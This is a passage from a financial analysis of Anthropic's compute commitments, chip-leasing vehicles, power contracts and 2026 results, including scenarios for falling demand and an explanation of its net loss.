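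Nobody had committed any financing for the Anthropic project, according to Nscale's prospectus, as reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Parekh's rule of thumb is at least $50 billion of investment per gigawatt, counting chips, buildings and power, so 460 megawatts would cost at least $23 billion. In the first half of 2026, Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million.

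Anthropic's amendment describes Nscale's duty to find financing as "best efforts", which usually means that a company must try hard but does not promise to succeed. If Nscale seriously tries and lenders turn it down, it has probably not broken the contract, and Anthropic would have little claim to compensation. Anthropic would owe nothing, but it would have lost the time it spent waiting. Parekh also mentioned a right for Anthropic to withdraw, tied to the West Virginia project.

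The two companies may still sign a second contract, which they were negotiating according to a report carried in KSL's *Anthropic, Nscale in talks for new $45 billion AI cloud computing deal*. The two contracts are easy to confuse because their values are almost the same. Anthropic has no obligation under the second unless it signs.

**Lambda**'s deal with Anthropic became public less than a week after Nscale's. It covers roughly 350 megawatts at a data centre that the developer Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, Texas, for about $35 billion.

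If Lambda does not secure its facility lease, $34.9 billion of the commitment ends. That is almost exactly the reported price of the Texas deal, so the condition seems to cover the whole deal. The Journal reports $86 billion for the two neoclouds, Lambda and Nscale. Subtracting Nscale's $44.6 billion leaves about $41 billion for Lambda, so about $6 billion of Lambda's contracts appear not to depend on the lease.

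Lambda can't install chips in the Texas building without the right to occupy it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would hold the lease on the site, in which case Lambda presumably needs a sublease from Nvidia.

The condition may already have failed by the time Anthropic's shares began trading. On November 19 the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that Lambda had missed a deadline for the lease and that Anthropic could now terminate the contract. He gave no source for the missed deadline, so the claim needs confirmation. He also wrote that Nscale had not yet found its financing.

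If Lambda missed the deadline while compute was still short, Anthropic would probably grant an extension, perhaps in exchange for a lower price, rather than cancel. At least until demand weakens, Anthropic's right to cancel is most useful for bargaining.

Both neoclouds face reluctant lenders and a more cautious Nvidia. According to Patience, Nvidia said that same week that its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", and that its commitments would apply only after a neocloud had its own financing and running capacity. Musk had written in October that debt markets were almost closed to companies relying on AI data centres alone. He sells competing capacity, so his view is not neutral, but Anthropic itself added a warning to the amendment that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if they can't get it, the capacity may come late, cost more or never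 arrive.

**AMD** is Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. It does not usually run data centres, so Anthropic would also need buildings and power before it could use the chips. The deal is reportedly for up to 2 gigawatts of chips. The conditions in the amendment, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, include "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". If the price is still open, the commitment is closer to an agreement to negotiate than to a purchase. Of the commitments covered here, it is the least reliable guide to what Anthropic will spend and how much computing capacity it will get.

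### If demand fell 30% below plan

Anthropic's customers can leave their contracts faster than Anthropic can leave its contracts with suppliers. Kahn reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Suppose that on February 1, 2027, Anthropic finds that it needs 30% less compute than planned, and expects this to last. Assume that it had planned to use exactly the minimums in its three large cloud contracts, that each minimum is spread evenly over the contract's term, and that SpaceX has delivered everything. The table shows the monthly bills and how soon they could stop.

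| Supplier | Monthly bill ($ billion) | What Anthropic can do | Payments could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.4 | Nothing | July 2033 |
| Amazon | 0.9 | Nothing | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | 0.6 | Cancel tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver | June 2033 for the rest |
| SpaceX, first agreement | 3.1 for both agreements | Give notice on February 1 | May 2, 2027 |
| SpaceX, second agreement | (included above) | Give notice in March | Between May 30 and June 29, 2027 |
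| Nscale | 0 until built, then about 0.6 | Wait to see if Nscale finds financing | Before they start, if it doesn't |
| Lambda (Texas) | 0 until built | Terminate, if Lambda missed the deadline | Before they start |
| AMD | Unclear | Rely on any condition that has not been met | Unclear |

The first four suppliers cost $6.0 billion a month. The obvious response is to use 30% less of each, but this saves nothing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft charge for the minimum anyway, and SpaceX charges a monthly fee for as long as the agreements last. (If Anthropic had planned to buy more than the minimums, it could at least drop the excess.)

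Anthropic can save money only by ending the SpaceX agreements. If it did, it would still pay SpaceX between $9 billion and $15 billion after February 1, depending on how the fee is split between the two agreements and on which day in March the second initial period ends. Its monthly bill would fall to $2.9 billion by July, less than half its previous level.

That is a larger cut than 30%, and whether it is too large depends on SpaceX's prices. Short-term compute is more expensive than compute under long contracts. If SpaceX charged twice as much as the others for the same computing, it would supply about 35% of the planned capacity. Ending both agreements would then leave 65%, just under the 70% that Anthropic needs. If SpaceX charged the same, only 48% would remain, and Anthropic would do better to end only one agreement or to use the threat of leaving to get a lower price.

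The neoclouds add nothing to the bill at first but could later. A fall in demand does not by itself release Anthropic from the Nscale contract. If Nscale secured its financing in the spring of 2027, Anthropic could owe about $7 billion a year for capacity it no longer wanted, unless another exit applied. The chip leases through Broadcom and the long contracts for power and buildings would add to that.

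If Anthropic had already given up the SpaceX capacity and demand fell by a further 30% in 2028, it would have no large contract left that it could end at short notice. Its minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft would run for another five years, and those to Amazon for another eight. As Zinner pointed out, these contracts entitle suppliers to payment but do not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Its best hope would then be to renegotiate.

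Anthropic may lose this flexibility even if demand doesn't fall. It says in its filings that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first. Each unit of computing would then cost less, but Anthropic would lose its only large contract that it can end within three months.

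## Who pays to build the data centres and buy the chips?

Other companies are buying the chips and building the data centres, and they expect to earn the money back from Anthropic's rent. Global Data Center Hub listed them as landlords, developers, chip lessors and cloud providers. Anthropic's own capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than 650 times that amount.

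"Revenue-capex gap" is therefore an inexact name for Anthropic's position. Its revenue in those six months was 34 times its capital expenditure. The term better describes Amazon or Microsoft, which pay for data centres before earning income from them. If sales are lower than expected, they can stop building and still own what they have built. Anthropic must keep paying rent on whatever it has signed for, and may own nothing when a chip lease ends.

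AI companies rent partly because they want to show stock market investors high future profits and low future debt, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Renting only partly achieves this. The money a landlord borrows to buy chips stays off Anthropic's balance sheet, but the leases go onto it once they start.

### How a chip lease works

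The first of Anthropic's very large chip leases got its financing in June 2026. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced a $35 billion transaction with its rival Blackstone to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of capacity. It works like this:

1. Apollo's lending business, Atlas SP Partners, set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to hold the chips and the debt.
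2. The vehicle borrows from banks and other investors, drawing the money in stages.
3. It buys TPUs, which Broadcom produces with Google.
4. It leases the TPUs to Anthropic for five years. They go into data centres run by Fluidstack, reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.
5. Anthropic pays rent, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders.

The vehicle borrowed in three layers, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. If money runs short, the junior lenders take losses first.

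| Layer | Amount | Cost to the vehicle | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes sold to banks | About $6 billion | One percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Senior notes sold to other investors | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5%, plus a small discount | No |

Shortly before the deal closed, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) put it at about $36 billion, with $25 billion in the middle layer. The $36 billion and $35 billion deals in press reports are the same deal.

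Accounts of Broadcom's support differ. The Paypers describes a promise to cover interest if Anthropic falls short, while Smalera describes support for the value the chips would retain if the lease went wrong. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. Five years of interest on $30 billion of senior debt would be far less than that, so the promise must also protect the principal.

Broadcom's support made the loan much cheaper. The senior debt, which is the larger part, costs 2.75 percentage points less than the junior debt, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Senior debt would be somewhat cheaper even without Broadcom because its lenders get paid first, but lenders were plainly relying on Broadcom. They did not even get an early look at Anthropic's accounts, according to The Paypers.

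If the vehicle borrowed $35 billion at 6%, close to the average rate of the three layers, and Anthropic's rent repaid all of it with interest in five equal annual payments, the rent would be about $8.3 billion a year, or $41.5 billion in total. The real rent will differ because the vehicle draws its loans in stages and its owners want a profit.

### The second vehicle

On October 26, the day Anthropic published its S-1, four financial firms announced a second vehicle almost twice the size of the first. The vehicle will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

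Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. It totals about $43.5 billion, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves about $19.5 billion of riskier second-lien debt. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, by the Chinese financial reporter 董, cites The Wall Street Journal for a different split of about $42 billion in senior debt and $18 billion in junior debt. Those amounts total only $60 billion, so the Reuters split fits the announced $63 billion better.

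Blackstone is providing $9 billion, about half of the second-lien debt. The announcement calls Blackstone the only provider of the "committed portion", which suggests that the other half had no committed lender yet.

If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount, Broadcom must cover the difference. Bloomberg found these terms in a regulatory filing, and 董 summarised them.

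Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding, and the vehicle's debt has shrunk in step with the lease. Broadcom's floor is 72.5% of $40 billion, or $29 billion. If the equipment sells for $15 billion, Broadcom pays the remaining $14 billion. The first-lien lenders, who are owed about $27.6 billion, are repaid in full. The second-lien lenders, who are owed $12.4 billion, get $1.4 billion at most. If the equipment sells for $30 billion, Broadcom pays nothing.

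The resale value of used chips therefore determines how much Broadcom would lose. That value is hard to predict, because a newer chip may do the same work with much less electricity. Broadcom considers it unlikely that it will have to pay.

Lenders wanted a higher return this time than in June. Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10%, according to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*, compared with 8.5% interest on the junior debt in June. The June lenders also got a discount of one or two cents on the dollar, but that adds less than a percentage point a year to their return if the debt runs for several years.

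The second deal came less than five months after the first, and Broadcom's support for the two vehicles now totals up to $72.5 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short period.

### Broadcom's loan and the $125.2 billion of rent

Broadcom has also offered credit to Anthropic itself. In an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, it committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, or IOUs, in place of rent on its chips. Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic never receives this money in cash, so it can't spend it on anything else.

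Paying with the notes is expensive. They carry 9% interest, compounded quarterly, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent with notes and leaves them outstanding for five years, it owes $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, so existing shareholders may bear some of the cost. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it did not expect to issue any of the notes before its IPO, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Anthropic had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April.

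If Anthropic defaults on certain payments or duties, a large part of its lease obligations could fall due immediately, and its use of the facility's notes to pay them could be limited.

The notes could finance about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion TPU lease, which covers five years of rent for chips from Broadcom. The $125.2 billion excludes interest, according to Forlini, and does not appear to include the buildings or electricity. It averages about $25 billion a year, though payments will increase as chips arrive.

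Adding the vehicles' $98 billion of financing to that rent without checking for overlap would count the same chips twice, because the borrowed money buys the chips and Anthropic's rent repays it. The $63 billion deal is part of a capacity agreement that Broadcom had already announced, so the rent on those chips is probably included in the $125.2 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the $125.2 billion also includes the June deal. In September, Reuters put Anthropic's Broadcom leases at about $161.2 billion, which is $36 billion more, the size of the June deal as first reported. That suggests the smaller total leaves the deal out. But interest could also explain the difference. At 9%, the interest on $125.2 billion repaid in equal annual payments over five years is also almost $36 billion.

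### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic leases these chips under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. When it buys cloud computing, Amazon or Google supplies the building, power, chips and staff together. Under Anthropic Direct, partners such as Fluidstack find the land and power and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. The first such data centre opened in 2026.

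Anthropic's strategy, as Global Data Center Hub quoted it, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). The company can wait because Claude runs on several makes of chip, so it can lease a building now and choose whichever chips are the best value when the building opens.

Chips cost far more than the building around them, so leasing the building before ordering the chips delays the largest part of the decision. If demand for Claude disappoints before Anthropic orders the chips, it is left with a long lease on an empty building, which is bad but much cheaper than a full one. Anthropic loses this flexibility once it signs for the chips, as it already has for the $125.2 billion.

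Anthropic expects the programme to save money in the long run and to make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but it must do more of the work of getting everything ready at the same time. If a building is late, a cloud customer waits, while a company that has leased chips and a building from different suppliers may have to pay for one while it waits for the other.

### Power contracts that outlast the chips

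Anthropic's 20-year power and data centre agreements are long enough to cover four consecutive chip leases. The agreements are take-or-pay, and their price rises every year. Where a site has its own gas-fired power plant, Anthropic also pays for the fuel, with no cap on the cost.

One of the long leases is public. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the data centre company TeraWulf has a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky and will deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028.

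The developer needs terms like these to borrow, because a gas plant takes decades to pay for itself and lenders will not finance one for a single customer who can leave after five years. Global Data Center Hub concluded that power for Anthropic's data centres could not be financed without the take-or-pay and fuel terms.

Power contracts leave Anthropic with a different risk from the chip leases. If it has too many chips in 2029, the problem mostly ends when the leases do, within a few years, but it may still be paying for unneeded power in 2047. To use that power, it will have to fill the data centre with new chips three more times and find financing each time. Power plants are also harder for lenders to move than chips, which they can take to another data centre and sell.

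The duty to keep paying for an unused site is probably a greater risk to Anthropic than the uncapped fuel cost. A one-gigawatt gas plant running all year would burn about 70 trillion British thermal units (BTU) of gas, assuming a plausible rate of 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour. Each $1 rise in the gas price per million BTU would therefore cost Anthropic about $70 million a year. Even a $5 rise would cost about $350 million a year, which is small beside the $50 billion or more that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs to build and equip.

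Anthropic could try to sublet a site it did not need. That would be easy today because power is in high demand, and better chips will get more computing out of the same electricity. But Anthropic would most likely have spare power after a general slump in AI, when other companies would have spare power too.

Anthropic has also taken on two smaller power obligations. It guaranteed up to $500 million of another data centre company's electricity contract. It also promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. The second promise has no stated maximum, and its cost depends on how price rises are attributed to Anthropic's data centres.

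### Suppliers who are also investors

Several of the companies that sell compute to Anthropic also invest in it. The figures for Google and Amazon come from the S-1, as reported by Zinner.

| Company | What it sells Anthropic | Money already provided in recent deals | Further money on offer | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing and TPUs | About $10 billion, for shares | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 | Revenue targets and terms in some compute contracts |
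| Amazon | Cloud computing and Trainium chips | About $5 billion, for shares | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Targets for compute capacity |
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | None in notes expected before the IPO | Up to $42 billion, in notes | Only for rent on its chips |
| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts of chips | Unclear | Up to $5 billion | Unclear |

Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic and sells it cloud computing. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are also Anthropic customers, since they use Claude themselves or in their products.

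Amazon's position is the most complicated. It still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, because converting them into shares would take it over its 12% ownership limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Anthropic would then receive that much less cash from Amazon.

Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Anthropic says it has beaten every target so far. But if weak sales left Anthropic needing to borrow, it would also miss those targets, so Google could delay the money when Anthropic needed it.

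### Does the circle hide risk?

Critics call this circular financing. A supplier gives a customer money, the customer uses it to buy the supplier's products, and the supplier reports a sale. If the supplier's own money funds enough of its sales, demand looks stronger than it is. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", which would need enough revenue to support all the financing.

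The arrangements are also hard for outsiders to see. Cape Fear Advisors says that before the S-1 came out, anyone trying to understand the $35 billion vehicle had to piece it together from four other companies' filings.

The companies involved reply that they are investing to meet customer demand. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the need for AI compute "continues to grow at an extraordinary pace" and the $63 billion deal proved money was available to finance it. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, made a similar case. Both companies profit from these deals, so their statements are weak evidence of demand, but Anthropic is short of compute and has customers waiting to use it.

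The amounts also weaken the strongest version of the criticism, that suppliers are creating an illusion of demand. Google's recent investment and further offer total $30 billion, about 26% of the $114.5 billion minimum that Anthropic owed Google according to the S-1. Amazon's investment and offer total $20 billion, or 18% of what Anthropic owes Amazon, and Broadcom's notes cover about a third of the TPU rent. Most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers or outside investors, so suppliers could not keep up an illusion of demand on this scale for long.

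The critics have a stronger case about what would happen if Anthropic failed. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose that customer, be left with unpaid notes and have to pay on its guarantees, all at the same time. The guarantees would also cost more than usual, because a default would put a huge number of used TPUs on the market just as their largest renter disappeared. A bank that lent to both Broadcom and one of the vehicles might think it had spread its risk, even though both loans depended on Anthropic.

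### Tighter credit

The Bank of England gave a similar warning about the whole industry on November 26 in its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one area could spread to others.

The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also put the same companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, which includes their existing debt, leases, purchase contracts and guarantees. This is not a forecast of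 losses, as the companies will probably meet most of these obligations without trouble.

The $4 trillion covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It excludes Anthropic's own leases and Broadcom's guarantees to the chip vehicles. But four of the six companies supply Anthropic, and some of their borrowing and commitments are for capacity that Anthropic has agreed to rent.

Lenders were already growing wary during negotiations over the second vehicle. Some banks considered pulling out because they thought the pay was too low for the risk, according to the Journal's account as 董 relayed it. Tan spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and kept the banks in by agreeing to higher interest and stronger protection against losses.

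The next test may come in the first quarter of 2027, when the banks hope to sell about $21 billion of bonds to pass on roughly half of their loans. They have capped the interest rate on those loans, so if market rates rise before the sale, they will have to sell at a loss or keep the loans. Keeping them would leave the banks less room to make new loans.

There are signs that borrowing the money could be difficult. Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre that Lambda runs, even after roughly doubling the yield. The Journal also reported that Apollo had not finished selling the debt from the June deal, but Apollo said it had.

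Expensive credit is much less of a problem for Anthropic than no credit. If a vehicle borrows $63 billion for five years at 8% instead of 6%, the annual payments rise from about $15.0 billion to $15.8 billion, or 5.5%. Anthropic could probably afford the increase, but if lenders refuse altogether, the chips don't arrive. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a deal that fell through in early 2027 would leave it short of compute in 2028.

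### Late buildings

Even a fully funded data centre can open late, because it also needs a site, permits, a grid connection or a power plant, and local people who will put up with it. Public opinion in the United States has been turning against new data centres, largely because of rising electricity prices.

Some of Anthropic's plans are at an early stage. When Anthropic and AMD announced their deal, they wanted the chips running in 2027 but had not yet chosen the data centres. Fitting chips into an existing building can be quick, but building a new site with its own power usually takes longer.

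Power may also run short later. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* cites a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that US data centres will need 194 gigawatts by 2035, up from 56.1 gigawatts now, and that the country will be 19 gigawatts short even with gas generators on site. Because the forecast is national and looks nine years ahead, it is a poor guide to whether a particular building will open in 2027. The progress of each site matters more for Anthropic's unstarted leases, which all begin by 2028.

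The big cloud companies charge only as they deliver, so a delay would not always cost Anthropic money. With leased chips, a delay would cost it money if rent starts when the chips arrive rather than when they are running, because each month in storage would use up one of the 60 months Anthropic is paying for.

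## How does Anthropic's revenue compare with its spending now?

Anthropic earns enough to pay for its compute but not quite enough to cover all its operating costs while it waits for its cheaper data centres to open. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion, compute expense of $9.9 billion, and other operating costs, such as salaries, of $7.7 billion. That left an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents for each dollar of revenue.

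A year earlier Anthropic was much further from breaking even. In the first half of 2025, it spent twice its revenue on compute alone.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute expense ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | $0.50 |
| All of 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
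| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

The half-year figures come from the S-1, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from the November 2 amendment. The second-quarter compute expense is calculated from the growth rate Cape Fear Advisors published, and the first-quarter expense is the half-year total minus the second-quarter expense.

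The last column shows revenue per dollar of all compute, most of which goes to research, so it doesn't measure the profit margin on selling Claude. Less than a third of the compute served customers in the first half of 2026, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $5.40 of revenue. If Anthropic did more research next quarter, its revenue per dollar of compute would fall even if Claude were just as profitable to sell.

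Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use Claude. Usage-based services brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous twelve months.

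Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy accounted for 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It could lose part of that revenue by enforcing the policy more strictly.

### Why the ratio fell in the third quarter

Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, while compute expense rose 77%. Anthropic added $1.26 of revenue for each extra dollar of compute expense in the third quarter, down from $3.14 in the second.

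The main reason is that Anthropic needed more computing capacity than it had reserved, so it rented extra at short notice. This short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, just over half of the quarter's compute expense. Anthropic wrote in the amendment that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its long-term contracts, wording that doesn't specify how much more.

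If the short-term compute cost 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, Anthropic paid a premium of about $1.7 billion. Without that premium, revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.07, almost exactly the second-quarter level, so the premium could explain the entire fall. But SpaceX began supplying Anthropic in May, so some of the second quarter's compute was probably expensive too. In that case, either the premium was higher than 50% or something else contributed to the fall.

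Price cuts explain a small part of the 36-cent fall in the ratio. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, interpreted as a sign of pressure from cheaper competitors. Adding the $600 million back would raise the ratio from $1.72 to $1.78. The actual effect may be smaller, because some customers presumably used Claude more once it was cheaper.

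Quarterly sales growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed a period when users disliked some of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also repeated claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The slowdown is hard to square with a shortage of compute, since a company that is turning customers away should be able to sell any capacity it adds. Both could be true if Anthropic used much of the new capacity for research, but the split between research and customers that Downing reported covers only the first half of the year.

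The short-term compute may have come mostly from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that the $5.0 billion nearly matches the $5.03 billion SpaceX reportedly received from Anthropic in the quarter, but did not claim they are the same money. If they are, the expensive part of Anthropic's bill will grow before it shrinks, because SpaceX's fee is still rising.

### What turned the profit into a loss

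Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Computing costs only partly explain why that profit disappeared, though MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) blamed them. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute expense by $4.3 billion, so the extra revenue covered the increase in compute and left $1.1 billion over.

However, other operating costs rose by $2.6 billion, from $5.0 billion to $7.7 billion. Most of the rise came from $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. These charges are non-cash, presumably because Anthropic donates shares instead of money.

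Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Even with the charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.1 billion if its compute expense had risen only as fast as its revenue. The loss therefore resulted from the charges and the faster rise in compute expense together, and Anthropic named both in the amendment, as Rijo reported.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives employees as pay. This rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.46 billion in the third, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. If the margin had stayed at 19%, the adjusted profit would have been roughly $750 million higher. That is probably the best estimate of how much the expensive compute hurt, since Anthropic said the fall in the margin was primarily due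 to it. (Mowshowitz's article gives a third-quarter margin of 11%, from an earlier Bloomberg report. The amendment replaced that figure.)

The adjusted profit makes the business as a whole look more profitable than it is. It leaves out about $3.0 billion of costs, of which roughly $1.0 billion is not for donations and must be mostly pay in shares. That pay is a real cost because staff would want more cash without it, and each new share reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company. Leaving out the donation charges is fairer if they turn out to be unusual, but a matching programme may well produce more of them.

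### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net losses are far larger than its operating losses. For the first nine months of 2026, its net loss was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue. Almost all of that loss comes from an accounting rule for its convertible notes.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented translation company, borrows $10 million by issuing a note that converts into one million shares, each then worth $10. A year later, its business has gone so well that each share is worth $30. The note is now worth $30 million, and if Larkspur reports it at its current value, it must record the $20 million increase as an expense, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the holder gets the one million shares agreed at the start.

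Existing shareholders do give up part of the company to the note's holder, but Larkspur agreed to that when it borrowed the money. Larkspur records the expense only because the company became more valuable, and it would record a gain if the company's value fell.

The table splits Anthropic's net loss into its parts and adds the cash that its operations brought in.

| 2026, $ billion | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
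|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Higher value of convertible notes and similar instruments | 72.4 | 21.9 | 94.3 |
| Other items, by subtraction | 7.7 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |
| Cash flow from operations | +3.9 | +2.7 | +6.6 |

Some columns are off by $0.1 billion because of rounding. The "other items" come after operating profit in the accounts, where companies record interest, taxes and other financing costs.

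A revaluation accounted for 90% of the first-half loss, and running the business accounted for less than 1%. Revaluation also caused most of Anthropic's losses since it began. Those losses totaled $156.2 billion by September 30, including $135.1 billion from revaluing convertible notes, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). Its other losses totaled about $21 billion.

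These charges should shrink now that Anthropic has listed, if most of the notes convert to ordinary shares. Mowshowitz considered the notes effectively converted by October.

Because the measures differ so much, reporters and bloggers drew opposite conclusions from largely the same accounts. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) called profit "still elusive", while Mowshowitz cited Anthropic's cash flow and wrote that the company was profitable. "Roughly breaking even" is more accurate than either description. Mowshowitz is right that the $80.7 billion doesn't measure running costs, but cash flow is not profit, and Anthropic had an operating loss in the half-year he was describing.

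### Cash

Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in both periods, despite the operating losses. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) gives the nine-month total as $6.569 billion, and Eastmoney gives the same figure, rounded.

Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter but positive cash flow, mainly because about $3.0 billion of its costs were donation charges and pay in shares, which use no cash. Adding them back to the operating loss gives $2.5 billion, close to the $2.7 billion of cash that came in. The difference was larger in the first half, probably in part because of when customers paid and suppliers billed. Advance payments and later bills improve cash flow for a while without making the business more profitable. Anthropic may also have earned a good deal of interest on its savings.

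Operating cash flow may become a worse guide to Anthropic's spending in 2027, when many of the leased chips arrive. US accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of an asset's useful life much like a loan, so repayments of principal count as financing and don't reduce operating cash flow. A five-year chip lease could easily qualify. If Anthropic's leases do, it could pay Broadcom and others billions of dollars a year that never appear in its operating cash flow. Its operating profit would also look better, because that figure excludes the interest on such leases.

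Anthropic had $131.9 billion on September 30, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. An unused $14.8 billion credit line brought the total available to just under $147 billion. Almost none of this came from customers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned.

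The stock market listing was expected to add a lot more. Anthropic was selling about 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer, and existing shareholders were selling the rest. At the planned price, Anthropic's shares would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

If Anthropic had no revenue, its $131.9 billion in savings would pay its contracted bills for about a year and a half. Few companies have savings or bills that large.

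### Three different gaps

The gap between Anthropic's revenue and its spending can refer to any of three comparisons. Revenue exceeds spending in one and falls short in another, and in the third the result depends on which month's revenue is used.

| What to subtract from revenue | Revenue used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute expense in the same period | Third quarter, $17.0 billion | +$7.1 billion |
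| Contracted payments due by September 2027, $70.7 billion | Third quarter, times four: $67.8 billion | –$3 billion |
| The same payments | October pace, for a year: $81 billion | +$10 billion |
| All commitments to 2045, $900.9 billion | Third quarter, times four: $67.8 billion | About –$830 billion |

In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion more on compute than it earned in revenue. Revenue overtook compute spending in the first quarter of 2026, and the difference has grown in every quarter since, even in the third, when revenue per dollar of compute fell.

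At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $39.5 billion a year on compute. It already has $70.7 billion in compute payments due in the next year, so its compute spending is set to rise nearly 80% above that rate even if it signs no new contracts.

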